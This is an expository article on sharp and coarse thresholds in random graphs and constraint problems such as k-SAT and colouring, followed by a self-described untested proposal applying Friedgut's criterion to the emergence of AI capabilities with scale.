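A threshold can be "rather coarse" without being coarse in the strict sense. For example, the tribes property needs only one layer of "and" gates and one "or" gate, but its window shrinks to zero at the rate 1/log N.

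Reasoning in the other direction, from thresholds to circuits, Gamarnik, Mossel and Zadik (2023) show in *Sharp Thresholds Imply Circuit Lower Bounds* that no circuit of bounded depth and polynomial size can compute a property with a sharp enough threshold. Their result holds at any critical density and for random inputs, not just specially chosen hard ones.

Gamarnik writes in a talk abstract of the same title that this verifies a conjecture from Kalai and Safra's survey. The theorem of Linial, Mansour and Nisan does not apply directly to sparse random graphs, so the proof uses small circuits to convert between dense and sparse inputs. For instance, taking the "and" of ten inputs of density one half gives an input of density about 0.001.

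Connectivity shows why the threshold has to be "sharp enough". A two-layer circuit can test for isolated vertices. It has one "or" gate for each vertex, which checks whether any of that vertex's n − 1 possible edges is present, and a single "and" gate that combines the answers. On a million vertices at density (log n)/n, this circuit is wrong about connectivity in only two or three graphs in a million. Connectivity has a sharp threshold, but its log-slope grows only like log n, which is slow enough for such a simple circuit to be right on almost every random graph.

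## Proving a threshold sharp by ruling out small structures

Friedgut's theorem describes coarse thresholds, but mathematicians mostly use it to prove that a threshold is sharp. These proofs work by contradiction and don't require knowing the probability curve or the exact critical density. They usually have four steps.

1. Suppose the threshold is coarse. Then, at some density in the window, there is a structure of bounded size that is reasonably common and makes the property much more likely when we plant it.
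2. Show that no structure this common guarantees the property by itself.
3. Show that planting any other structure of bounded size helps no more than adding a limited number of random ingredients.
4. Show that so few random ingredients make almost no difference, which contradicts step 1.

For the property of containing a triangle, the argument fails at step 2, because triangles are common at the critical density.

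### Random k-SAT

The k-SAT problem was a main motivation for Friedgut's theorem. It has n variables, each true or false. A clause joins k of them, each possibly negated, with "or". For k = 3, one possible clause is "x₁ or not x₅ or x₇", which is false for only one of the eight combinations of values of its variables. A formula is a collection of clauses, and it is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true.

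With k = 3, a thousand variables allow about 1.33 billion different clauses, and a random formula includes each with probability p. Adding a clause can't make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, so unsatisfiability is a monotone property. A convenient measure of density is the number of clauses per variable.

Perkins describes the experiments that drew attention to the problem. In 1992 Mitchell, Selman and Levesque ran standard solvers on random 3-SAT formulas. As they added clauses, the proportion of satisfiable formulas fell steeply from near 1 to near 0, and the running time peaked at about the same point.

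A simple count gives an upper bound on the satisfiability threshold for random 3-SAT. With n variables and r clauses per variable, the average number of satisfying assignments is about 2^n · (7/8)^(rn), which tends to zero as n grows if r is above 5.19. Calculations by physicists put the threshold near 4.27, but the first question was whether it is sharp.

Istrate, in *Coarse and Sharp Thresholds of Boolean Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, carries out the four steps for a broad class of problems that includes k-SAT, starting from a strengthened form of Bourgain's theorem. If the threshold for 3-SAT were coarse, then for infinitely many n some formula F of bounded size would appear in random formulas with probability above a fixed positive constant, and planting F would raise the chance of unsatisfiability by a fixed amount.

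F must be satisfiable. The average number of copies of a small formula with v variables and s clauses is of order n^v · p^s, and p is of order 1/n² near the threshold. Creignou and Daudé proved that a minimal unsatisfiable formula with s such clauses has at most 2s − 1 variables. The average number of copies of such a formula is therefore at most of order 1/n, so it appears too rarely to be F.

F is therefore satisfiable, and we can fix its variables to values that satisfy it. This is at least as restrictive as planting F, so it must also raise the chance of unsatisfiability. Because all variables play the same role, we may fix the values of randomly chosen variables instead.

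A limited number of random clauses can then have the same effect. Suppose that a formula is satisfiable, but that half of its variables are false in every satisfying assignment. Fixing a random variable as true makes the formula unsatisfiable with probability 1/2. A random clause also makes it unsatisfiable if all three of its variables belong to this half and none is negated, which happens with probability 1/64. Adding 64 random clauses therefore makes the formula unsatisfiable with probability at least about 63%. If F has several variables, we replace the fixed values with random clauses one at a time. The number of clauses needed grows very quickly with the size of F, but it doesn't depend on n.

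The last step is to show that so few clauses can't matter in a large formula. *A Sharp Threshold for k-Colorability* (Achlioptas and Friedgut, 1999) proves this by finding the monotone property most sensitive to density, which is having at least the average number of ingredients (here, clauses). With a million variables and 4.27 clauses per variable, the number of clauses typically varies by about 2,070, so adding 64 changes the probability of that property by only about 1.2 percentage points. For any fixed number of added clauses, this change tends to zero as the number of variables grows. F therefore can't raise the chance of unsatisfiability by a fixed amount, so the threshold must be sharp.

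### A sharp threshold without a known location

Friedgut proved that the k-SAT threshold is sharp for every fixed k of at least 2. This means there is a critical ratio c(n) of clauses to variables such that a random formula is almost surely satisfiable if its ratio is below c(n) by any fixed percentage, such as 1%, and almost surely unsatisfiable if its ratio is above c(n) by any fixed percentage.

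Friedgut did not prove that c(n) converges as n grows. As far as his theorem shows, the critical ratio for 3-SAT could keep drifting between 4.2 and 4.3 forever, even as the window around it narrows. The satisfiability conjecture is that c(n) tends to a constant for each k. It is true for k = 2, where the constant is 1.

General theorems also give only weak bounds on the width of the window. According to Perkins, the bound for k-SAT is of order p_c/log log n, and log log n is 2.6 for a million variables and 3.3 for a trillion. Abbe and Montanari showed that a modestly stronger bound, of order p_c/(log n)^(1+δ) for some δ > 0, would be enough to prove the satisfiability conjecture.

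Even without a location, knowing that the threshold is sharp helps to find one. Let Z be the number of satisfying assignments. A standard inequality shows that the probability of having at least one is no less than

(average of Z)² / (average of Z²).

If this ratio is at least 10% at some number of clauses per variable, random formulas with that many are satisfiable at least 10% of the time. The threshold is sharp by Friedgut's theorem, so random formulas with slightly fewer clauses per variable are almost surely satisfiable.

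This method stops working before the threshold. As clauses are added, the satisfying assignments split into clusters, and eventually a few large clusters contain almost all of them. Two randomly chosen satisfying assignments then often come from the same cluster and resemble each other. This makes the average of Z² far larger than the square of the average of Z, so the lower bound becomes useless.

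Ding, Sly and Sun avoided the problem by counting clusters instead of assignments. In a proof over 300 pages long, they proved the satisfiability conjecture for all k above some fixed value and confirmed the threshold location that physicists had predicted for these k. As of Perkins's survey in August 2024, the conjecture had been proved only for k = 2 and for large k, so it remained open for 3-SAT.

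### Three colours and two

A graph is k-colourable if we can give each vertex one of k colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. A graph that is not k-colourable stays that way when we add edges, so not being k-colourable is a monotone property. Achlioptas and Friedgut proved that this property has a sharp threshold for every fixed k of at least 3.

They first had to show that the planted graph is colourable. With three colours, a random graph is almost surely not colourable when its vertices have more than 5.42 edges on average, so p_c is at most a constant times 1/n. At such densities, a balanced graph of bounded size is common enough for step 1 only if it has no more edges than vertices.

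A graph that is not 3-colourable must contain a part in which every vertex has at least three edges to other vertices in that part. Otherwise we could keep removing a vertex with at most two edges until none were left, then put the vertices back in reverse order, and each would have a free colour. The smallest graph that needs a fourth colour is the complete graph on four vertices. A random graph on a million vertices at density 5/n contains, on average, about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ copies of it.

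The planted graph must therefore make colouring harder through its edges to the rest of the graph. The number of these edges is bounded, so we may assume they affect at most M outside vertices. Once we fix the colours of the planted graph, each of these vertices loses one possible colour.

Achlioptas and Friedgut replaced each lost colour with random edges. For example, suppose that 10% of the vertices are red in every valid colouring. Forbidding red at a random vertex then has a 10% chance of leaving no valid colouring. Adding a random edge has a 1% chance of doing so, because both of its ends must belong to that 10%. Adding a hundred random edges therefore has at least a 63% chance.

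Each replacement squares the probability, so M lost colours may require up to M · 2^(2^M) random edges, which is 768 for M = 3 but about 21 billion for M = 5. Adding 21 billion edges would be negligible only in a graph with far more than 10^20 edges. The proof works because n can grow without limit, but it gives very little information about how narrow the window is in a graph of ordinary size.

As with k-SAT, the location of the threshold could still change with n. Perkins writes that locating the threshold for three colours is the only problem still open from Erdős and Rényi's original paper on random graphs.

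With two colours, the threshold is coarse. A graph is 2-colourable exactly when it has no cycle of odd length, so a triangle rules out a 2-colouring. Achlioptas and Friedgut point out that their proof fails for two colours because the planted graph could be a triangle, which appears with positive probability near p_c.

We can calculate the limiting probability for two colours. At density c/n with c below 1, the approximately Poisson cycle counts have averages c^j/(2j), as before. Adding these over the odd lengths j gives an average number of odd cycles of

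c³/6 + c⁵/10 + c⁷/14 + … = ¼ · log((1 + c)/(1 − c)) − c/2.

The probability that there are none, and hence that the graph is 2-colourable, tends to

((1 − c)/(1 + c))^(1/4) · e^(c/2).

The probability that the graph is 2-colourable is 0.98 at c = 0.5, 0.75 at c = 0.9 and 0.44 at c = 0.99. When c is above 1, an odd cycle almost surely exists. In the limit, the graph has a 10% chance of not being 2-colourable at density 0.74/n, a 50% chance at 0.98/n and a 90% chance just below 1/n. The window is about 26% of p_c wide, however large the graph is.

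### Which constraint problems are coarse

Both k-SAT and colouring are constraint satisfaction problems. Each has variables, a set of possible values and one or more kinds of constraint, which we apply to randomly chosen variables. If there are only two values and all kinds of constraint are equally likely, we can tell from the constraints whether the threshold is sharp.

Creignou and Daudé proved that two features of a constraint lead to a coarse threshold, and conjectured that the threshold is sharp in all other cases. Istrate proved the conjecture. The classification excludes trivial problems in which setting all variables to the same value always satisfies the constraints.

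One of these features is that a constraint forces the value of a single variable. A few such constraints can force all the variables of another constraint to take values it forbids. The simplest example is k-SAT with k = 1, where each clause is either "x" or "not x". A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when it contains both clauses for some variable. The average number of such pairs is np², so p must grow by a factor of √21.85, or about 4.7, to cross the window. With a million variables, the critical density corresponds to only about 1,670 clauses.

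Two clauses are enough to cause a contradiction, so the property is local and its threshold must be coarse. *Thresholds and expectation-thresholds of monotone properties with small minterms* (Friedgut, Kahn and Shikhelman, 2013) proves a bound that puts the 10% point at no more than 0.45 times p_c when witnesses have at most two ingredients, with or without symmetry. In this example, it is 0.39 times p_c.

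The other feature is that a constraint forces two variables to have different values. In 2-colouring, every edge is a constraint of this kind. A cycle of such constraints can't be satisfied if its length is odd, because the values have to alternate around the cycle.

By this classification, 2-SAT has a sharp threshold. The clause "x or y" neither fixes a variable nor forces the two to differ, and this makes contradictions less common. An odd cycle with s edges has s vertices, so the average number of such cycles at density c/n stays constant as n grows. A contradictory 2-SAT formula with s clauses has at most s − 1 variables, so these formulas are rarer by a factor of at least order n.

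For example, the clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or z" and "not x or not z" can't all be true, because the first two force x to be true and the last two force it to be false. A random formula with n variables and one clause per variable contains about 1/(16n) copies of this contradiction on average, or about 0.00000006 for a million variables.

With more than two values, the constraints are harder to classify. Suppose five colours are arranged in a ring, and the two ends of every edge must have neighbouring colours. Longer odd cycles can be coloured this way, but triangles can't, because no three colours on the ring are all neighbours. When c is below 1, every component of the graph almost surely has at most one cycle, so the probability that the graph can't be coloured tends to 1 − exp(−c³/6). This probability reaches 10% at c = 0.86 and is only 15% as c approaches 1. The 10% point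 is therefore at least 14% below p_c, and the threshold is coarse even with five colours.

Michael Molloy found an example in which small obstructions matter only because of a very large structure. The variables take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. A third of the constraints require two variables to be different, and the others require them to be in the same half, either {0, 1} or {2, 3}. Once the density is high enough, the same-half constraints link a fixed fraction of the variables into one component. Variables in this component are then limited to the same two values, so an odd cycle of "different" constraints among them is contradictory.

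We can calculate the chance of this from the size of the large component and the formula for odd cycles. If each variable appears in 2.9 constraints on average, the problem is unsatisfiable with probability about 11% for any large n. At these densities, no small set of constraints is contradictory by itself, yet the threshold is coarse. Planting an odd cycle with enough same-half constraints attached to each variable in it almost guarantees that the cycle joins the large component. This fits Friedgut's result that, when a threshold is coarse, planting some common structure of bounded size makes the property almost certain.

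In Molloy's example the two kinds of constraint have unequal probabilities, but Istrate gives an equivalent version with equal probabilities. His paper leaves open the general classification for more than two values.

### Colouring larger sets and colouring edges

The threshold for 2-colourability can be sharp instead of coarse in hypergraphs, where an edge can contain more than two vertices. A 2-colouring is valid if every edge contains both colours. *Property B for random non-uniform hypergraphs* (Ryn and Kozik, 2026) proves that 2-colourability has a sharp threshold when every edge has at least three vertices, even if edges of several sizes occur in fixed proportions.

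Short cycles, which are an obstacle in graphs, do not prevent a colouring here. If three-vertex edges form a ring in which neighbouring edges share one vertex, each edge also has a vertex of its own. We can colour the shared vertices in any way and then use each edge's own vertex to supply a missing colour.

Ryn and Kozik use Friedgut's approach to prove sharpness because comparing the averages of Z and Z² only shows that a colouring exists with positive probability. They apply a condition for coarse thresholds that Hatami and Molloy proved for a general model of random constraint problems, and then follow Friedgut's argument for edges of a single size. Together, the comparison of averages and the sharpness proof almost locate the threshold for large edges. If all edges have ten vertices, the threshold is close to 355 edges per vertex. For mixed sizes, each edge with k vertices has weight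 2^(−k), and the critical total weight per vertex approaches (log 2)/2 as the smallest edges get larger.

Ramsey theory has a similar contrast. Suppose we colour each edge of a graph red or blue and try to avoid a particular structure in a single colour. If the structure is a star of three edges meeting at one vertex, we can't avoid it once any vertex has five edges, since at least three of them have the same colour.

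Vertices with five edges first appear at densities of order n^(−6/5), where the graph almost surely consists of small trees. If no vertex has more than four edges, we can colour the edges of these trees with two colours so that each vertex has at most two edges of either colour. At these densities, such a colouring is therefore almost surely impossible exactly when some vertex has five or more edges. Having such a vertex is a local property, and the density must grow by a factor of 21.85^(1/5), or about 1.85, to cross its window.

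The threshold is sharp for the property that every colouring of a graph's edges with two colours contains a one-colour triangle. Friedgut, Vojtěch Rödl, Andrzej Ruciński and Prasad Tetali proved this in 2006, using Friedgut's criterion and a new extension of Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a tool for dividing large graphs into parts that resemble random graphs. The critical density is of order 1/√n, where n is the number of vertices. The smallest graph with this property is the complete graph on six vertices, and the average number of copies of it at this density is of order n^(−3/2). Other graphs of bounded size with the property are also too rare, so the structure that forces a one-colour triangle must have a number of edges that grows with n.

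The table compares the examples.

| Problem | Threshold | Common small obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| k-SAT with k = 1 | Coarse | The clauses "x" and "not x" |
| k-SAT with k = 2 or more | Sharp | None |
| Colouring a graph with two colours | Coarse | Short odd cycle |
| Colouring a graph with three or more colours | Sharp | None |
| Five colours in a ring | Coarse | Triangle |
| Two colours, edges of three or more vertices | Sharp | None |
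| Avoiding a one-colour star with three edges | Coarse | Vertex with five edges |
| Avoiding a one-colour triangle | Sharp | None |

A problem's wording doesn't reliably show whether its threshold is sharp. The threshold for colouring a graph with two colours is coarse, but it becomes sharp if we allow a third colour, or if we keep two colours and give each edge three vertices. To classify a problem, we have to identify the small structures that make it fail, or nearly do so, and check whether they are common at the critical density.

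### When Friedgut's theorem does not apply

Some sharp thresholds belong to properties that are not monotone, so Friedgut's theorem doesn't apply to them. *Random Turán Theorem for the Fano Plane* (Hoshen, 2026) proves one such result by direct calculation. The Fano plane is a set of seven points and seven triples in which every pair of points belongs to exactly one triple. A random collection of triples on n points has the property if every largest subcollection that contains no Fano plane is bipartite, meaning that we can divide the points into two parts with no triple entirely inside one part.

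If there are very few triples, the whole collection is almost surely bipartite and the property holds. It fails at intermediate densities and holds again above

p = Θ · n^(−2/3) · (log n)^(1/6),

where Hoshen's equation for the constant Θ gives about 1.76. The threshold at this upper density is sharp.

We can see where the constant comes from by dividing the points into two equal parts and keeping every triple that crosses between them. The result contains no Fano plane, because the Fano plane is not bipartite. We could add a triple from inside one part unless it completes a Fano plane with six crossing triples. On average, it can do so in about μ = (5/64) · n⁴p⁶ ways, and the probability that it completes none is roughly e^(−μ). There are about n^(7/3) inner triples, up to logarithmic factors, so none of them can be added once μ exceeds (7/3) · log n.

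The threshold is sharp for much the same reason as the connectivity threshold. With a million points, a 1% increase in p near the critical density reduces the average number of unblocked triples by about 86%, and the reduction gets larger as n grows. This calculation treats the division into two parts as fixed, but the best division depends on the random triples. Much of Hoshen's proof deals with that dependence.

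## Which AI capabilities have the local form

To apply Friedgut's criterion to an AI capability, we first have to choose what corresponds to an edge and what corresponds to the density, because capabilities don't come with a definite list of components as random formulas and random graphs do. We can then ask whether the capability is, in the words of *Combinatorial theorems in sparse random sets* (2010), locally or globally determined.

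No published work seems to apply this criterion to AI capabilities. The classification below is therefore a new proposal, and nobody has tested it on trained systems. Most of its figures come from arithmetic.

### What a translation needs

The ingredients could be skills, facts or correct steps, as long as each is either present or absent. The density p is the probability that a given ingredient is present. It has to rise with scale, meaning the size of the model and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. We also need a pass mark to turn performance into a yes or a no.

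The probability of success can mean the share of tasks that one model solves. A coarse threshold then appears as a score that rises smoothly from one model to the next. The probability can also mean the share of training runs that produce a model able to solve one particular task. In that case, a coarse threshold means that the ability appears at different times in different runs, as the first triangle does in random graphs.

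The choice of pass mark can move a threshold far. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) calls an ability emergent if its score is below the pass mark at some smaller scale and stays above it from some larger scale onward. If the score at scale s falls short of perfect by at most a/s^α, the ability passes a mark τ by scale (a/(1 − τ))^(1/α). With α = 0.5, raising the mark from 50% to 90% makes that scale 25 times larger.

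A pass mark can also produce a sharp threshold by itself. If an exam has 1,000 independent questions and the pass mark is 80%, the chance of passing rises from 10% to 90% as accuracy per question rises from 78.4% to 81.6%. Such an exam is a majority vote with a higher quota, and that range narrows as the exam gets longer.

The theorems also require independent ingredients, a monotone property and a very large number of ingredients, conditions that have not been established for AI. Skills learned from the same data probably arrive together rather than independently. Monotonicity can also fail. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that adding examples of simple tasks to a prompt can make open-source models worse at a task that combines them. The ingredients in that study are examples in a prompt, so the result doesn't show that larger models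 lose abilities. Since any real system has a fixed size, the factor by which p must grow is more informative than the label "sharp" or "coarse".

Four simple forms cover many of the capabilities people discuss:

1. One success anywhere is enough.
2. The task requires a short, fixed list of ingredients.
3. Every step of a long task has to be right.
4. Any skill has to combine with any other.

### One success anywhere

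A system needs only one counterexample to refute a conjecture, and it may need only one exploitable fault to break into a program. Capabilities like these have the same form as containing a triangle, because there are many possible witnesses, each is unlikely, and one is enough.

Suppose a program has 1,000 faults, and the system finds a fault if it makes three particular observations, each with probability p. The average number of faults found is 1,000p³. The Poisson rule used for small subgraphs gives a 10% chance of finding at least one fault at p = 4.7% and a 90% chance at p = 13.2%, which is 2.80 times as high. If the program had 8,000 faults, both values of p would halve and their ratio would stay the same.

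At the 90% point, the system finds at least one fault in the program 90% of the time, but it finds any given fault only about 0.2% of the time. Someone who tested it on a few known faults would conclude that it could hardly find any.

For witnesses of k ingredients the factor is 21.85^(1/k), so the window is widest when a single ingredient is enough. For example, if a system makes many independent attempts at a problem and somebody can recognise a correct answer, the success rate per attempt has to grow about 22-fold to raise the chance of at least one success from 10% to 90%.

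### A short, fixed list

Other tasks require particular ingredients that can't be substituted. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, discuss a well-known test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader has to resolve the pronoun "they", understand "because", and know something about councilmen, permits and demonstrators.

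If we count these as five independent ingredients, the chance of having them all is p⁵. That chance rises from 10% at p = 63% to 90% at p = 98%, so p increases by a factor of 1.55. For k ingredients the factor is 9^(1/k). This equals the lower limit in Fleischmann's argument about bounded witnesses, so no property whose witnesses have at most k ingredients can have a narrower window than a fixed list of k.

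| Ingredients per witness | One success anywhere: 90% ÷ 10% point | Fixed list: 90% ÷ 10% point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.85 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 1.25 |

All of these thresholds are coarse, but if a task needs ten particular skills, a 25% rise in p changes the usual result from failure to success.

### Every step of a long task

For a task with many steps, whether the capability has the local form depends on what we measure. If each of n steps is independently correct with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is p^n.

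| Steps | Accuracy per step at the 10% point | Accuracy per step at the 90% point | Growth in accuracy | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.43% | 98.95% | 1.25-fold | 19.6-fold |
| 100 | 97.72% | 99.89% | 1.02-fold | 21.6-fold |
| 1,000 | 99.77% | 99.99% | 1.002-fold | 21.8-fold |

As in the earlier example where every ingredient has to be present, the threshold is sharp in accuracy but coarse in error rate. For 100 steps, the accuracy per step rises by about two percentage points across the window, while the error rate falls from 2.28% to 0.105%.

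One error anywhere is enough to fail the long task, just as one success is enough in a search. When the task is measured by error rate, failure is therefore a local property whose witnesses are single errors, which is why the factor approaches 21.85.

How long a system takes to cross the window depends on how its accuracy improves. If accuracy rose by one percentage point a year, a system would cross the window for a 100-step task in a little over two years. More often, error rates fall by a constant factor each time resources are multiplied by a given amount. Arora and Goyal use a scaling law in which the avoidable part of a language model's prediction error roughly halves when its parameters and training data both grow tenfold. If errors per step fell at the same rate, which is a further assumption, a model would need between four and five such tenfold increases to cross the window, so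 the capability would arrive very slowly even though its threshold is sharp in accuracy.

Checking the work changes the width of the threshold. Suppose the system notices every error and can retry each step once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, so a witness of failure consists of two errors. For 100 steps, the accuracy per attempt has to rise from 84.9% to 96.8%. The task becomes possible at a much lower accuracy than without retries. The error rate has to fall by a factor of 4.65 instead of 21.6, so the change is faster by that measure.

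### Skills and the texts that use them

A general assistant has to combine skills in ways nobody listed in advance. Several authors model this with graphs that link skills to texts or to one another.

In Arora and Goyal's theory, each piece of text requires k skills chosen at random, and a language model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that use the skill. Its competence at several skills together is its success rate on questions about texts that use all of them. The theory doesn't require identifying the skills.

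The model's errors may not fall on random texts, so Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to show that, whichever texts the model gets wrong, most skills can't have much more than a proportional share of the errors. They then join texts in pairs, so that each joined text uses twice as many skills and the model gets it wrong at most twice as often. So once the error rate has halved, the guarantee for pairs of skills is as good as the earlier guarantee for single skills.

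Under their scaling law, each tenfold increase in parameters and data at least doubles the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence. Three such increases take it from single skills to sets of at least eight. This is the trade-off we saw for long tasks, where doubling the number of steps requires halving the error rate.

This argument does not imply a sudden change, and Arora and Goyal consider "slow emergence" the more accurate term. Their result is still strong. Ten thousand skills form about 400 trillion sets of four, far more than any training corpus could contain, so a model competent at even a tenth of these sets must have learned to combine skills that never appeared together in its training data.

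### When learning one skill unlocks another

A slightly different model does produce a jump. Liao, Chang and Hong (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, keep the links between texts and skills but add a learning process. Their simplest learner acquires a skill from a text only if it already knows every other skill in that text. Each new skill can make more texts usable, so learning can cascade.

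Let c be the average number of skills in a text and R the number of training texts per skill. In the limit of many skills, the share of new texts the learner fails to understand, ε, satisfies

ε = 1 − exp(−c · exp(−cR(1 − ε))).

For c = 3, 4 and 5, Liao and colleagues find that this share drops abruptly when R reaches about 1, 1.5 and 2.5, respectively. Texts with many skills delay learning because few of them start with only one unknown skill, but they make the eventual cascade larger.

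Solving the equation shows how large the jump is. For c = 3, the learner understands 10% of new texts at R = 0.88. At R = 1.04 the share jumps from 20% to 74%, and it reaches 90% at R = 1.24. The threshold for understanding a given text is therefore coarse, with a sudden rise inside its window. For c = 5, the share jumps from 2% to more than 99.9% at R = 2.46, so the window shrinks to a point and the threshold is sharp. A few extra texts can't start the cascade, because it depends on the share of all texts with only one unknown skill left.

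These locations depend on what we assume about the learner. If it can learn from texts with two unknown skills, the jumps for c = 4 and 5 move to about R = 0.5 and 0.6.

Liao and colleagues also join two learned skills whenever they appear in the same text, and ask when a fixed share of all skills forms one connected component, known as the giant component. Their calculation assumes that skills are learned independently. For c = 1 and c = 2, it disagrees with their simulations on graphs with 20,000 skill and text nodes. They attribute the difference to the independence assumption, which can therefore fail even in a simple mathematical model.

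### Skills that must combine

In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) model emergence as the appearance of a giant component in a graph of skills. They sort skills into levels and link two skills of the same level if training texts bring them together often enough and the model has acquired their prerequisites. They also assume that a model that can combine skill A with B and B with C can combine A with C. The model can then do a task if paths of links connect all the skills the task needs.

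They treat each level as a random graph G(n,p) whose vertices are skills. If each skill has c links on average, the share γ of skills in the giant component satisfies

γ = 1 − exp(−cγ).

Erdős and Rényi found that a giant component exists only when c is above 1. Similar giant components appear in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), on neural networks trained on a formal language, and in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), on the computing power a model uses to answer.

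The ability to do a given task grows gradually, even though the giant component appears suddenly. A task that needs m given skills succeeds if all of them are in the giant component, which happens with probability γ^m. With m = 5, this probability is 0.02% at c = 1.1, 7% at c = 1.5, 32% at c = 2 and 74% at c = 3. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% takes 2.5 times as many links.

| What has to combine | Links per skill at the 10% point | Links per skill at the 90% point | Ratio | Threshold |
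|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two given skills | 1.20 | 3.13 | 2.60 | Coarse |
| Five given skills | 1.58 | 3.95 | 2.50 | Coarse |
| A hundred given skills | 3.87 | 6.86 | 1.77 | Coarse |
| Half of all skills | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1 | Sharp |
| All of 1,000 skills | 6.07 | 9.16 | 1.51 | Sharp |

All rows except the last are limits for a very large number of skills. The last row is the connectivity threshold, whose ratio tends to 1 as the number of skills grows, while the ratios for two, five or a hundred given skills stay the same. "Any skill can combine with any other" is therefore a sharp property if it covers every skill, but a coarse one if it covers only the few skills that a typical task needs.

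### Why five given skills are local in disguise

A coarse threshold should come from small witnesses, but combining five skills doesn't seem to have any, because the path that joins two given skills gets longer as the graph grows. With a million skills and two links each on average, that path typically has about 20 links.

A skill usually fails to join the giant component because it has no links, or because the few skills it leads to have no others. A path that leads far enough outwards almost surely reaches the giant component. *The giant in random graphs is almost local* (van der Hofstad, 2021) makes this exact for a broad class of random graphs. If two vertices in large components rarely lie in different ones, the share of vertices in the giant component equals the probability that an exploration following edges outwards from a random vertex never dies out.

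A few steps of exploration are almost always enough to tell whether a skill is in the giant component. At two links per skill, 79.8% of skills start a path of at least five links, and 79.7% are in the giant component. We can therefore replace "all five skills are in the giant component" with "each of the five skills starts a path of five links", which has witnesses of at most 25 links. In a large graph, the two properties differ only 0.3% of the time at two links per skill and about 1.2% of the time at the 10% point, the largest difference within the window.

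Friedgut's theorem describes this kind of approximation. The version in *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation* covers the example because it doesn't require symmetry. Naming five particular skills breaks the symmetry that Friedgut's version for graphs relies on.

Nayak and Varshney nevertheless plot accuracy as a step when model size increases, for tasks that need skills of a single level. The step probably comes from their formula for the links. Two skills are linked only if they appear together a minimum number of times in the training data, so the probability of a link rises steeply with model size. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, and a link requires at least 20 texts that use both skills. The success rate on a five-skill task then rises from 10% to 90% when the average number of such texts per pair grows from about 9.3 to 10.1. That is a 9% increase, compared with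 the 2.5-fold increase in the number of links.

### The case against the classification

The last example raises a serious objection. The same task has a wide window if the ingredients are links and a narrow one if they are texts, and the theory doesn't determine which to choose.

More generally, suppose p grows like s^b, where s is the scale of training. If p has to grow by a factor F to cross the window, then s has to grow by F^(1/b). For witnesses of three ingredients, F is 2.80, so s has to grow by a factor of 7.8 if b = 0.5 and 1.23 if b = 5. Friedgut's theorem does not constrain b. We could even treat the capability itself as the only ingredient, which would make every capability local with a factor of 9, but this would be useless for prediction even though it is mathematically valid.

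Even when it is agreed what counts as an ingredient, it may be unclear how many a task has. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) represents a task as a graph of skill uses, some of which need the results of others. The simplest case is a chain that repeats one skill, say 100 times. If the model either has the skill or lacks it, the task has one ingredient, and p must grow by a factor of 9. If each use can fail independently, the task has 100 ingredients, and p must grow by a factor of 1.02. The framework also covers chains of different skills and tasks that branch and merge, where some failures may be shared and others independent.

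Real capabilities also mix the forms, and the transition width of a mixture can differ from that of its parts. For example, a hard proof might have 1,000 independent routes, each with 100 steps that all have to be right. Finding a working route is a search for a single success, while each route is a long task. The chance of completing at least one route rises from 10% to 90% as the accuracy per step goes from 91.2% to 94.1%. This reduces the error rate by a factor of only 1.5, whereas the same rise for a single route requires a factor of 21.6. So the long task is no longer gradual in either measure when there are many ways to complete it.

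The skill graph has its own problem, because its links may not behave like edges. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests whether language models can combine skills they learned separately, using 27 ordered pairs of digit tasks and further experiments on editing records. Being good at each skill did not determine whether a model could combine them. Compatibility depended on the context and on which learned version of a skill the model used. If a link holds only in one order or for one version of a skill, a chain of such links need not connect the skills at its ends.

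We also can't tell from a smooth curve whether a capability has the local form. In Nayak and Varshney's model, accuracy on a task that draws on skills from many levels is an average of many steps at different model sizes, so it rises smoothly or pauses at plateaus. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes, from models in which a network learns separate skills one by one, that total performance can improve smoothly even when each skill appears abruptly.

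These objections are right about the main point, which is that a capability has a form only relative to a choice of ingredients and a measure of density. So the classification can predict something only if we fix the ingredients beforehand and measure them separately from the task. For a 100-step task, we can measure the accuracy on single steps, raise it to the 100th power and compare the result with the success rate on whole tasks. If the two numbers differ, either the steps don't fail independently or they are the wrong ingredients.

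## What measurements of AI systems show

Published measurements of AI systems rarely record the ingredients of a capability separately. Most plot a success rate against model size, training compute or task length. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about what a jump in such a plot means.

### Jumps in benchmark scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. As training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) increases, the score on a test of such an ability stays near the level of guessing over a long range and then rises well above it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. The score of Google's LaMDA jumped similarly at about 10²³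 operations.

Later models have overcome some failures that looked permanent. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings in context, even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which used the same kind of architecture, later beat chance when trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

These charts show one model at each size, and the sizes are far apart. The 13-billion- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 differ 13-fold in training compute. If the density of ingredients grows in proportion to compute, the triangle's window, which spans a factor of 2.8, fits easily between them, and a coarse threshold would look like a jump.

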